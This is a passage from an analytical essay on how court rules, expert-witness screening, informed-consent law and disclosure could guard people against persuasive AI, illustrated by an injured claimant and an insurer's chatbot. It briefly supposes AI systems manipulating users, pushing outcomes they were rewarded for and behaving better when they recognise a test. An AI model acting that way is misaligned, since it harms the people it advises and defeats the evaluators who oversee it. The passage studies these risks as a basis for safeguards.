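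In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, Skladany proposes acting earlier, by keeping research on behavioural economics and neuroscience out of AI training data. Skladany accepts that AI might still work out the same human weaknesses from ordinary writing, and would allow exceptions for uses such as medical research. The proposal would probably do little about an AI that persuades mainly by listing facts.

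### Capping length and speed

Limits on how much a persuader can say have the most direct experimental support. The AI in Hackenburg's experiment lost its whole lead over coached debaters when researchers limited its messages to about 50 words and slowed its replies. A regulator could impose similar limits on chatbots that argue for a company's interests. Enforcing the limits wouldn't require anyone to judge whether the arguments were sound, but they could face a free-speech challenge.

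A limit on each message wouldn't be enough, because a chatbot could keep sending messages for hours. The conversations in the experiment lasted about 14 minutes, so the result supports a cap on the whole conversation better than a cap on single messages. The cap would also have to cover all of a company's chatbots together, or the company could get around it by using several.

The limited AI made only about a third as many factual claims, so targets lost true and useful information. Regulators could reduce this loss by limiting only systems with an interest in the target's decision. The insurer's chatbot would have to be brief, while an assistant the young woman had chosen could explain the release at any length. Even then, the cap would only bring the AI systems measured so far down to the level of champion debaters, and it might not be enough for a hypothetical stronger system.

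### What these limits rely on

Limits on speech depend heavily on being able to hold the persuader to account. A judge can interrupt a lawyer, declare a mistrial or refer the lawyer for discipline, but the California figures show that judges don't always use these powers. A regulator could fine a company that ignored a word limit, whether its AI was a system researchers have measured or a stronger hypothetical one, but it could do little about a copy that someone ran anonymously on rented machines.

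Screening content also requires someone who can check the persuader. In court, the opposing lawyer usually notices improper content and objects, but nobody does this in a private conversation with a chatbot. A checking program could catch many of the false claims that AI systems have made in tests. It would catch much less if a hypothetical stronger system misled people using only true statements. Word limits don't require such a checker, because counting words is equally easy however clever the argument is.

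It is practical for a judge to rule on objections one at a time because a person can only talk so fast and to so many people. AI removes those limits. A cap on the length and pace of what an AI says would slow it down but wouldn't limit its reach, since a company could still hold millions of short, slow conversations at once.

Blocking a message before it reaches people requires very little of them, whereas an instruction to disregard it requires them to ignore something they have already heard. Such an instruction would probably work worst against a superhumanly persuasive AI, because people find it hardest to ignore what they have good reason to believe.

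## Screening and testing expert witnesses

Ordinary witnesses may generally tell a jury only what they saw or heard, but expert witnesses may give opinions on subjects the jurors know little about.

Suppose the young woman's surgeon testifies that she will probably need a second operation within ten years, and a specialist working for the insurer testifies that she probably won't. The jurors need experts because they can't predict what will happen to a broken leg, and for the same reason they can't easily tell which expert is right. Like Goldman's layperson, they have to rely on indirect signs. Joel Cooper and colleagues reported in 1996 that impressive credentials made an expert more persuasive to mock jurors only when the testimony was hard to understand, and therefore hard for them to check.

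### Deciding which experts a jury may hear

The oldest American test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923). James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington, D.C., wanted an expert to tell the jury that he had passed an early lie-detector test based on blood pressure. The trial judge refused and the appeals court agreed, because the technique had not yet gained "general acceptance" among specialists. Under *Frye*, a judge can rule on a method without understanding it, by finding out what people in the field think of it. But the test excludes sound methods that are too new to be generally accepted, and it lets in old, unsound ones if all their practitioners believe in them.

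The U.S. Supreme Court replaced *Frye* in the federal courts with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two children with birth defects had sued the maker of Bendectin, a morning sickness drug their mothers took. The company relied on more than 30 published studies of over 130,000 patients, none of which had found that the drug caused birth defects. The families had eight experts, who cited animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and an unpublished reanalysis of the company's studies. The Court told judges to assess an expert's method themselves, and suggested some questions:

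- Can anyone test the theory or technique, and has anyone done so?
- Have other scientists reviewed it, and has a journal published it?
- What is its known or potential error rate, and do any standards control how people use it?
- Do specialists generally accept it?

The Court told judges to assess an expert's method rather than the conclusion. When the case went back to the appeals court, the families' experts failed the new test and the company won.

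*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended this duty to experts who rely on experience instead of science. After a tyre blew out on a minivan, killing a passenger, an engineer who had examined the tyre mostly by sight and touch blamed a defect. The Court let the trial judge exclude the engineer's opinion. It also let judges choose which *Daubert* questions suit a particular expert, but required experts to be as rigorous in court as in their ordinary work.

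Under Rule 702 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence*, whoever calls an expert must show the judge that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. The rulemakers added the "more likely than not" wording in December 2023. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that many courts had been leaving these requirements for the jury to weigh, even though the screening was supposed to protect jurors.

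### How well judges screen

Judges may also struggle to assess scientific evidence. When Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state trial judges for a 2001 article, only about one in twenty could clearly explain what it means for a theory to be testable or what an error rate is. Some states still use *Frye* instead of *Daubert*, but the choice may matter little. If *Daubert* helped defendants, those sued in *Frye* states should have moved their cases to federal court, where *Daubert* applies, more often than those sued elsewhere. Edward Cheng and Albert Yoon checked this in 2005 and found no sign that the state's test made a difference.

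The worst failures have been in criminal cases. In 2009 the U.S. National Research Council concluded that, apart from DNA analysis, no forensic method had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a particular person consistently and with high certainty. Courts had been admitting bite marks and hair comparisons for decades. In 2015 the FBI reported on 268 older trials in which its examiners' testimony about hair had helped the prosecution. In 257 of them, the examiners had made scientifically unsupported statements, often overstating how much a match proved.

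Fingerprint examiners had given evidence for most of a century before anyone measured their accuracy on a large scale. In a 2011 study by Bradford Ulery and colleagues, 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints, and the researchers knew which pairs came from the same finger. The examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of the comparisons where the prints came from different people, and wrongly ruled one out in 7.5% of those where the prints came from the same person. A juror who knows nothing about fingerprints can use those figures, and they are a better guide to whether to believe an examiner than a long, confident explanation would be.

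### The pull of whoever is paying

An expert with a sound method may still lean towards the client. In 2013, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues tested this by paying 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files and score how dangerous each offender was, using two standard instruments (*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*). Before the scoring, the researchers deceived some of the experts into believing they were working for the prosecution and others into believing they were working for the defence.

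Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference that size means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the same offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. The effect was larger on the instrument that requires more personal judgement than on the one that mostly counts facts such as age and past convictions. Murrie and colleagues attribute the bias to only some of the experts. Lawyers couldn't have caused it by picking experts who already agreed with them, because the experts were assigned to sides at random.

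In real cases, lawyers choose which experts to call. Suppose honest surgeons' estimates of the young woman's chance of a second operation average 40%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If her lawyer consults five surgeons and calls the one with the highest estimate, the jury will hear about 52% on average. If the insurer consults five others and calls the one with the lowest, the jury will hear about 28%. Both surgeons gave honest, unslanted estimates, but the jury doesn't hear from the other eight. An AI system whose answers had the same average and spread would make this far worse, because a party could ask it a thousand times and present the highest answer, which would average about 72%.

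### Making the expert work for the court

England tries to weaken the expert's tie to the client. Under Part 35 of its Civil Procedure Rules, in force since 1999, an expert's duty to help the court overrides any obligation to whoever is paying. Parties need the court's permission to use an expert. The report must give the substance of the expert's instructions, and where specialists disagree it must set out the range of opinion and explain the expert's own position. The other side can put written questions to the expert, and the court can order the rival experts to meet and list what they agree on. A party that wants to replace its expert may have to hand over the first report, which makes it riskier to shop for a favorable opinion.

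English courts back the duty with penalties. In 2018 a judge gave a doctor a suspended prison sentence over a whiplash report. The doctor had first written that the claimant had recovered within a week. Then, at a solicitor's request and without examining the man again, the doctor changed the report to say that his symptoms were continuing. Since *Jones v Kaney* (2011), clients have also been able to sue their own experts for negligence. But these measures do little to reduce the bias Murrie found, because experts who don't notice their own bias will sincerely sign a statement of independence.

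The court can go further and order both sides to share a single joint expert. This saves money and removes the pressure to favour one client, but it leaves no opposing expert who might notice a mistake. In *Daniels v Walker* (2000), a dispute about the care that a road accident victim needed, the Court of Appeal therefore said that a party with good reasons to challenge a joint report may be allowed its own expert.

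American federal judges can appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706. The expert reports to both sides, and either side may cross-examine the expert. In the best-known example, a federal judge appointed a panel of four scientists in 1996 to review claims that silicone breast implants caused diseases of the immune system. The panel found no good evidence that the implants did.

Judges rarely appoint their own experts. In a survey published in 1993 by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, only about a fifth of district judges had ever done so, and about half of those had done it once. Judges said that few cases needed it, that they wanted to respect the parties' control of the evidence, and that they often learned of the need too late. It was also difficult to find someone suitable and decide who should pay. Most judges found the appointed experts helpful. The outcome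 almost always agreed with the expert's advice, which is also a reason for caution, because a neutral expert who is wrong may decide the case.

### Do opposing experts help jurors?

*Daubert* relies on cross-examination and opposing experts to expose weak evidence that gets past the judge. In 2008, Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera tested the use of opposing experts. Mock jurors read a criminal trial transcript in which a defence expert testified about research that was sound in some versions and flawed in others. Some jurors also read testimony from a prosecution expert, who either gave a general reply or explained what was wrong with the defence expert's methods.

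Participants who read a trial transcript convicted more often when a prosecution expert opposed the defence expert, whether or not the prosecution expert discussed the methods and whether or not the defence expert's research was sound. If the opposing expert had educated jurors, the testimony should have had more effect when the research was bad. Jurors instead became more sceptical of expert testimony in general. The result suggests that a party facing good science can greatly reduce its influence on jurors by hiring an expert to disagree with it, though a live trial might turn out differently.

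Cross-examination has a mixed record of helping jurors spot flaws in an expert's research. Kovera and colleagues reported in 1999 that questions about the flaws in an expert's study didn't make mock jurors better at telling good research from bad. In a 2015 experiment by Jacqueline Austin and Kovera, cross-examination did help jurors notice that a study lacked a control group. It may work when the lawyer understands one specific flaw and can teach it to the jury.

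Australian courts often have experts give evidence together, which lawyers call hot-tubbing. The experts first meet without the lawyers and write a joint report on where they agree and disagree. At the hearing they sit side by side, and the judge goes through the disagreements one at a time. Each expert explains a position, comments on the other's and may question the other directly, and then the lawyers ask their questions. An expert can't bluff as easily beside another specialist, and the joint report can leave far fewer disputes to resolve.

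Many judges who have tried concurrent evidence, in which opposing experts testify together, like it, and England has adopted a version. But the Australian law professor Gary Edmond has objected that the case for it rests largely on such endorsements rather than on evidence that it makes decisions more accurate. The format could also reward quickness or confidence in speaking, which the court was trying to discount. It suits judges sitting alone better than juries, because the judge has to know enough to run the discussion.

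### Proposed Rule 707 and AI evidence

Rule 702 already applies when an expert relies on an AI system. It doesn't clearly apply when there is no expert, for instance when a technician who ran a facial recognition program but doesn't know how it works tells the jury the result. Proposed Rule 707 would require AI output offered without an expert to meet Rule 702's standards. The law firm Proskauer cites one of the rulemakers' examples, an AI diagnostic report that concludes a doctor missed something.

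The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which Judge Furman chairs, voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposed rule on AI evidence, with the Justice Department dissenting. Public comments were mixed. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the rule would encourage parties to offer unreliable AI evidence. Law professor Andrea Roth, quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, replied that the existing rules already let such evidence in without an expert.

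On May 7, 2026, the committee revised the rule instead of sending it forward. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced its output, and would accept other proof only in exceptional circumstances. It would also require notice to the other side. According to Furman, under the draft's official note, judges should consider whether the system has been validated in similar circumstances and tested by evaluators independent of the developer, and whether the opponent can examine it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its answer, the judge should usually exclude the answer, but an expert could overcome this with validation studies showing a low error rate.

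That last provision is the most useful for dealing with a persuasive AI, which could give a convincing explanation for any answer, including a wrong one. Its error rate on questions with known answers is much harder to explain away. The note also raises the concern that nobody can cross-examine an AI. Judging by the jury experiments, losing cross-examination may matter less than courts think.

Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the committee met again in Boston on October 15. The advocacy group LCJ wrote in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* that the symposium planned for October was partly about whether the rule was necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck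 In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

The law professor Jeffrey Bellin would instead extend the hearsay rule and its exceptions to statements by AI, according to an abstract that Solum (2026) reproduces and recommends in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*. The hearsay rule generally bars witnesses from repeating what another person told them, but at present no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit.

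None of these proposals would do much about an AI that writes the human expert's opinion. In late 2026, a working group of England's Civil Justice Council recommended that experts declare when AI has produced or informed a significant part of a report. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that the group's co-chair, the judge Joanna Smith, urged experts to start at once. In a family case that year, an independent social worker had used Microsoft Copilot for a parenting assessment, and the judge felt unable to give the evidence considerable weight. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* reports that an American expert's use of ChatGPT for a report in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit also caused trouble at trial.

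### Testing an AI adviser

The best idea in screening expert witnesses is to test the expert's method and its error rate, and to ignore how eloquently the expert presents the conclusion. Most people will encounter persuasive AI outside court, where no judge screens it, but someone could still test it before it advises them.

Suppose an AI adviser tells injured people what their claims are worth. A tester could give it the files of 500 claims that juries had decided, with the verdicts removed, and compare its estimates with the awards. The cases would have to be newer than the system's training data, which might otherwise contain the awards. For yes-or-no questions, the number of test questions needed depends on how accurate the system must be. A system that answers 300 representative questions without a mistake probably has an error rate below 1%, since a system with a 1% error rate would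 do this only about 5% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 questions, again without a mistake.

The operator should also disclose the instructions it gives its AI system, as expert witnesses in English courts must disclose theirs. A system told to "help the user understand the release" and one told to "get the user to sign the release" can produce equally accurate sentences, but readers should treat those sentences very differently. Someone other than the operator should test the system with secret questions, because a company that knows the questions can train its system to answer them.

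It is easier to test whether an AI favours its client than whether a human expert does. Murrie and colleagues had to pay and deceive 108 experts to find out. A tester can give an AI the same file twice, changing only which side it is told it works for, and can repeat this with thousands of files and every new version of the AI. If the AI values a claim lower when the insurer is the client, the tester can publish the difference.

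### Questions without an answer key

If an insurer's chatbot played down the second operation, as the insurer's agent did, no test of its factual claims would detect the problem. Testers would have to measure results instead, for example by having volunteers play claimants and recording how often they settled for less than the claim was worth.

Some advice can't be checked against a correct answer. Suppose the young woman has a 60% chance of winning $200,000, of which her lawyer would take a third. On average she would end up with $80,000, and the insurer offers her $70,000 now. A tester can check the 60% by seeing whether people with similar claims win about six times in ten. No test can determine whether she should accept a 40% risk of getting nothing, because that depends on how badly she needs the money and how she feels about a trial. A superhumanly persuasive AI could have a perfect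 record of estimating odds and still talk her into either settling or going to trial. Its record might even make this easier, if she assumed that an adviser so reliable about odds must also be right about what she should do.

Predictions are hard to check when the outcome comes too late or not at all. If the AI says that her leg will be arthritic in twenty years, nobody will know whether it was right until long after the system is out of use. If she settles, she will never find out what a jury would have awarded her. A good record on short-term medical predictions is some evidence about long-term ones, but that evidence gets weaker the more the questions differ.

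### Which conditions expert testing needs

This safeguard needs someone who can check the persuader, but that person needs less skill than most other safeguards require. A tester who knows the answers doesn't have to follow the AI's reasoning or out-argue it. Testing should work for the systems measured so far, and it would keep working for a hypothetical stronger system on questions people can settle independently. It would fail if the system recognised the test and behaved better than usual, or if the system mostly gave advice that no one could check.

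A persuader is easier to hold to account when there is a record to check it against. An operator that must publish its instructions and test results can be fined for lying about them. An anonymous copy of a model has no certified record, so the most a tester can do is warn people not to rely on it.

Testing depends less than most safeguards on human limits to speed and reach, because one set of tests can cover every conversation that the same version of an AI has under the same instructions. But each new version needs testing again, and an operator can change the instructions in a minute.

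When a judge excludes an unreliable expert, the jurors don't have to do anything. Outside court, the young woman would have to look for an adviser's test results and understand that they cover the odds and not the decision. An untested chatbot could also persuade her that the results don't matter, if nothing stops it from talking to her first.

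## Informed consent: telling, understanding and choosing freely

Even an adviser who is always accurate can lead people into decisions they wouldn't have made on their own. Medicine protects against this mainly through informed consent, which means that a competent patient must give permission voluntarily, after learning what matters to the decision. The doctor may still try to persuade the patient, but the patient should know enough to refuse.

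### The parts of a valid consent

To operate on the young woman in traction, the surgeon needs her informed consent. She must be competent, meaning able to take in the choice and reason about it. Strong painkillers might leave her unable to do this for a few hours. The surgeon must tell her what the operation involves, its risks and the alternatives. She must understand what she hears and agree voluntarily, without being threatened or tricked.

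Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in *Informed Consent*, distinguish two meanings of the term. In the first, a patient authorises a treatment herself, with substantial understanding and without others controlling her choice. In the second, she completes the procedure that a hospital's rules require, usually by signing a form. In a 1982 survey of American doctors, only 26% connected informed consent with the patient giving permission, and 9% with the patient making a choice or stating a preference. Most thought of it as explaining things. A skilled persuader can therefore satisfy the hospital, and many doctors, even if the patient has decided little for herself.

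### Who decides what a patient should hear

In 1959 Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old typist at the FBI, had an operation on his spine for back pain. His surgeon knew that about 1% of these operations led to paralysis but didn't tell him. Canterbury fell from his hospital bed a day later, and within hours he was paralysed from the waist down. He recovered only partly. The surgeon testified that telling patients about the risk might put them off surgery they needed.

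In 1972, most American courts asked only whether other doctors would have told the patient about a risk. That year, in *Canterbury v. Spence*, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected this standard because it let doctors decide how much patients could know. The court held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant. Patients don't have to ask, since they may be "overawed by the physician or frightened by the hospital".

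Britain's highest court took a similar step in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, who was small and diabetic, was expecting a large baby. Diabetic mothers had a 9–10% risk of the baby's shoulders getting stuck during birth. She had a science degree, and her mother and sister were doctors. She told her obstetrician more than once that she was worried about the baby's size, but she didn't ask about specific risks, and the obstetrician didn't volunteer any. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and he was left with severe disabilities.

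The obstetrician explained that if she warned diabetic women about this risk, they would all ask for a caesarean, which she thought wasn't in their interests. The UK Supreme Court ruled that she should have warned Montgomery. It adopted the reasonable-patient test and added that doctors must disclose any risk they should know their particular patient would care about.

Both doctors kept quiet because they expected the facts to change the patient's mind. A better persuader could have disclosed the risk and still got the same decision. Montgomery's obstetrician might have said that the shoulders come through easily nine times in ten, and that simply changing the position of the mother's legs solves about 70% of the other cases, so about 97 births in 100 need nothing more. All of this is true by the court's own figures, and it sounds much less alarming than a 10% risk of an obstetric emergency.

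The courts also let doctors decide which options to present. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a cardiologist hadn't mentioned anti-inflammatory drugs to a 39-year-old man because he had no pain when she saw him and no clear diagnosis that called for them. He later died. The UK Supreme Court held that a doctor needs to mention only reasonable alternatives, and that the professional standard determines which are reasonable. If there are ten possible treatments and the doctor rules out six, with the support of a responsible body of medical opinion, the doctor needs to tell the patient about only the other four.

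*Disappointingly clinical* criticises the ruling as inconsistent with *Montgomery* and a threat to the progress that case made. The court was reasonably worried about overwhelming patients with unsuitable options. But whoever draws up a shortlist has a lot of influence over the choice, and a patient can't question the omission of a treatment she has never heard of. The same rule would work for a shortlist drawn up by an AI only if doctors checked what the AI had left out.

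### How hard a doctor may argue

Doctors may argue for a treatment. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, told them in guidance quoted in *Montgomery* that they may recommend an option but "must not put pressure on the patient to accept their advice". The court expected doctors to explain why they think one treatment is better, once the patient knows the case for and against each.

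The usual way to draw the line comes from a 1986 book by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. They define persuasion as influence through reason and argument, and coercion as influence through threats that the person can't resist. Manipulation covers most of what lies between, such as slanting information, playing on fear or flattering someone. In their view, whether manipulation makes a choice less autonomous depends on how hard the influence is to resist and how much it interferes with the person's understanding.

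Blumenthal-Barby (2012, *Between Reason and Coercion*) objects that resistance is the wrong test for influence that people don't notice. She would ask whether the influence blocks any options, whether the patient knows about it and how it works, and whether the patient would object if they knew. The relationship between the two people matters too. She wouldn't mind her husband using his charisma to get her to take out the garbage, but she might mind her doctor using his to get her to take a medication.

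Her questions suggest testing an AI persuader by imagining how it would explain its method. The explanation "I mentioned the second operation because you would want to know about it" passes easily, but "I mentioned it early because people like you forget early details" does not. The test catches some techniques that the EU's exemption for open persuasion might allow, since a system can be honest about its goal while hiding how it chose its words.

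None of this limits how good an argument may be. According to Blumenthal-Barby, the standard view is that rational persuasion is always permissible as long as the persuader believes the reasons are true. That condition means little for a language model, which can argue either side. The nearest substitutes are to check whether the model's reasons are true and whether it has left out any important ones.

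### The same figures can lead to different choices

Disclosing accurate figures doesn't settle what a patient will make of them. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky (1982) asked 238 patients with other illnesses, 491 graduate students and 424 doctors to imagine that they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Some participants received the figures as numbers of people still alive:

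| Out of 100 people | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Live through the treatment | 90 | 100 |
| Alive after one year | 68 | 77 |
| Alive after five years | 34 | 22 |

Others read the same figures stated as deaths, for example that 10 people in 100 die during or soon after surgery and none die during radiation. In results Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1986, 18% of those who read about survival chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read about deaths. Their explanation is that cutting the immediate risk of death from 10% to zero seems like a bigger improvement than raising survival from 90% to 100%.

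The wording swayed the doctors despite their medical training. According to *Puzzle*, a retelling on the website Statistics.com, 84% of them chose surgery when they read about survival, but 50% did when they read about deaths. McNeil and colleagues also made surgery more attractive by naming the treatments, and by giving life expectancy instead of the chance of being alive at each date.

These were imaginary choices, and real ones may be less sensitive to wording. Elie Akl and colleagues reviewed research on framing health messages in 2011 and found little if any consistent effect on people's behavior. People can also resist framing with some effort. Sammy Almashat and colleagues found in 2008 that the effect disappeared when participants first listed the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment.

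The finding still exposes a gap in disclosure law, because a surgeon can comply with the law using either set of figures. With ten such either-or choices, about things like wording, order and units, a presenter has 1,024 accurate versions to choose from. A human surgeon mostly uses one version out of habit, but an AI that talks to thousands of patients could learn which version gets each type of patient to agree.

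### Does compulsory disclosure work?

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in a 2011 article and a 2014 book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*, that laws requiring disclosure rarely achieve their purpose, in medicine or anywhere else. For disclosure to work, lawmakers have to choose the right information, the discloser has to present it well, and the recipient has to read it, understand it and use it. If each of these five steps worked 70% of the time, independently of the others, disclosure would work only 17% of the time.

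People also receive far too many disclosures to read, and each new one leaves less attention for the rest. Yannis Bakos and colleagues tracked people shopping for software online and found that only one or two in a thousand opened the licence agreement. Many patients don't want to make every decision themselves, as Schneider had argued in an earlier book. Lawmakers like disclosure because it seems to cost little and offends almost nobody, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider think its appeal can keep them from passing rules that would help more.

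Patients and research participants don't always understand what they are told. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* reports that many participants in medical research don't realise that they might receive a placebo, or that the study may not be for their own benefit, even after a plain explanation. Listing every serious risk can make a form too long to understand. The law partly accepts this. Under *Canterbury*, doctors have done their duty if they make a reasonable effort to explain, even if the patient doesn't fully understand. *Montgomery* is stricter, and rules out "bombarding the patient with technical information".

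In a randomized trial in American veterans' hospitals, Aaron Fink and colleagues found that asking patients to repeat the information in their own words raised average comprehension only from about 68% to 71%.

Patient decision aids have done better. These are booklets, videos or websites that set out the options for one decision and the chances of each outcome, and often help patients work out what matters most to them. *The Meaning of Screening* summarizes the 2024 review of these aids by Cochrane, a network that evaluates medical research. The review pooled 209 randomized trials with over 107,000 participants. People who used an aid scored 12 points higher on a 100-point scale of knowledge and were nearly twice as likely to judge the risks accurately. The review found no sign that the aids increased anxiety or regret.

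The effects on choices are harder to interpret. The Cochrane reviewers found that people who used an aid were 75% more likely to make an informed choice that matched their values. But *Effectiveness of Interactive Digital Decision Aids in Prenatal Screening Decision-making* found only one prenatal screening study that had measured this effect. That study found almost no difference, 94.2% with the aid and 92.7% without, perhaps because there was so little room for improvement. The 2017 edition of the Cochrane review found that people with aids chose major elective surgery about 14% less often, though the statistical significance was borderline.

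These trials show that people can learn a useful amount from a good explanation, and that it matters who writes it. They are compatible with Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument, because a decision aid is very different from a compulsory form. Its designers focus on one decision, test the aid on patients and usually have nothing to sell. International standards for decision aids also call for stating the chances in both positive and negative terms, which addresses the problem McNeil found. A law that required every seller to provide its own "decision aid" would probably produce more forms instead of better explanations.

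### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

The simplest disclosure about a persuasive AI is a label identifying it as an AI. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message supporting a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved support by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change this effect, although most participants believed them.

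The AI label increased the effect by an estimated 0.11 points compared with no label. Allowing for the margin of error, it could have reduced the effect by up to 1.7 points, which is less than a fifth. Older participants, however, responded less to messages labelled as AI-written than to those labelled as human-written. The researchers had corrected the messages' factual errors and chosen policies on which few people had strong views, so labels might matter more for other kinds of message.

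Other studies have found different results. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one experiment in which identical arguments were significantly less persuasive when labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human. In another, disclosing that the messages came from an AI made little difference when they suited the reader's personality. Tomaino's experiments suggested that a label may even backfire in conversation. Labels are weak protection against persuasion, though people have good reasons to want to know whether they are talking to an AI.

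### Better things to tell them

A label wouldn't help the young woman much with the insurer's chatbot, because it gives her no reason to doubt any particular thing the chatbot tells her. She would learn more from seeing the chatbot's instructions. Participants in the earlier experiment were persuaded less when they saw such instructions on a card.

The exact wording matters, because a company that had told its chatbot to settle claims for as little as possible could truthfully describe it as one that "helps customers resolve claims quickly". Instructions can also leave out the real aim. If the insurer had trained the model by rewarding it for cheap settlements, it might push for them even with instructions to be helpful and fair. The company would have to disclose what it rewarded as well. (Human advisers often have to disclose their conflicts of interest, with mixed results.)

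Even if she knew the chatbot's aim, she still wouldn't know what a second operation costs. To learn that, she needs a balanced summary by someone with no stake in her decision, such as an insurance regulator. Using the figures from the earlier example, the regulator might write that of 100 people with claims like hers who go to trial, about 60 win and 40 get nothing. Those who win keep about $133,000 after paying their lawyers. If she signs the release for $70,000, she can't ask for more, even if she needs another operation. The summary would fit on one page, and she would learn the omitted fact even if she hadn't thought to look for it.

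The summary is the most promising of the three disclosures, but it has limits. The trials mostly compared decision aids with usual care, not with a persuader who could answer every point on the page. A chatbot could agree that the summary is fair and then argue that she is an exception. Showing her the summary again just before she signs, when the chatbot can no longer reply, would therefore help. Somebody also has to write a summary for each kind of decision, which is practical for common operations and injury claims but not for most of what people ask a chatbot about.

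### Letting an AI obtain the consent

Hospitals and drug companies could also have an AI conduct the consent conversation. In *AI's Ability to Manipulate Decision Making Requires a Moratorium on Its Use* (2023), the law professor Bard called for the United States to ban persuasive AI from recruiting people into medical research until researchers know how to limit the danger. American ethics boards must approve in advance everything a study shows potential participants, but if an AI adapts to each person, the boards have no fixed text to approve. The AI could appear as a famous scientist to one person and a film star to another, or gradually take on the manner of someone the listener trusts.

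Bard is most concerned about drug trials, because companies struggle to find enough participants and the research isn't designed to benefit the people who enroll. Existing safeguards may also miss the problem. Mandava and Millum (2013), in *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants*, point out that discussions of improper recruitment had focused on coercion and excessive rewards, but a recruiter can manipulate people without using either.

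Research on AI and consent has so far focused mostly on clearer explanations, and the results are encouraging. Hannah Decker and colleagues reported in 2023 that a chatbot's descriptions of six common operations were easier to read and more complete than surgeons' own, especially about alternatives. In 2024 Rohaid Ali and colleagues used a language model to simplify hospitals' surgical consent forms from a university reading level to about that of a 14-year-old. Ziang Xiao and colleagues found that people who went through a study's consent form with a chatbot remembered more of it than people who read it alone. The medical ethicist Jemima Allen and colleagues have argued that delegating consent conversations to an AI could be acceptable, since surgeons often delegate them to junior doctors who know little about the operation.

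A ban on all AI in consent would give up these benefits, and Bard asks only for a ban on persuasive AI. But persuasive AI is hard to identify, because the same model can inform or persuade. An ethics board could test how the system behaves instead of approving a text. Suppose 30% of volunteers agree to join a study after reading a neutral summary, and 45% agree after talking to the AI. If the AI group also does better on a quiz about the study, better understanding might explain some of the increase. If they do no better, the AI has probably persuaded them without informing them. The board could also forbid impersonation.

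### What informed consent relies on

Informed consent depends mainly on the patient's ability to turn information into a decision. A good summary can help people do this when the persuader is one of the AI systems measured so far. A stronger hypothetical system might tell the young woman everything, answer all her questions correctly and still lead her to the decision its operator wanted. She would then be worse off in one respect than if it had hidden something, because the record of full disclosure would make her agreement very hard to challenge.

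Courts can hold a doctor accountable for not telling a patient about a risk, and they could do the same to a hospital or company that used an AI. It is much harder to hold persuaders accountable when they have disclosed everything, because the law of consent has no clear rule against being too persuasive.

Ordinary informed consent doesn't provide an independent person to check the persuader, since the surgeon who recommends the operation also explains it. Medicine adds one for a few decisions. Living organ donors, for example, get an independent advocate. A balanced summary offers a weaker form of the same protection but is easier to provide. The people who write it don't have to match the AI's skill in conversation, but they do have to know which facts the AI is likely to leave out.

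Human limits on speed and reach matter less in informed consent than in court. A surgeon's short appointments leave little time to wear down a reluctant patient, but also little time to explain. An AI could spend hours doing either. Limiting how often it may return to a question the patient has already answered would be more useful than only requiring more disclosure, which would give it more to say.

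## Requiring independent advice before serious decisions

For a few serious decisions, the law requires someone other than the persuader to explain what is at stake, but it often accepts an adviser who isn't fully independent.

### When trust makes a deal suspect

The cases of undue influence described earlier involved pressure, but English law also recognises a kind that requires none. In the 1870s Miss Allcard, a sister in an Anglican order, gave its superior almost everything she owned. The order's rules told her not to seek outside advice without the superior's permission. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), the Court of Appeal thought she could have had the gifts set aside even though nobody had pressed her to make them, but it rejected her claim because she had waited too long after leaving the order.

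Lord Nicholls set out the modern test for undue influence in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. A transaction is suspect if one person trusted or depended on the person who gained from it, and ordinary motives don't readily explain it. Signing over a house to a parent, unlike giving them a Christmas present, needs explaining. If a transaction is suspect, the person who gained must show that the other decided freely. In some relationships, such as doctor and patient, the court presumes that one person had influence over the other.

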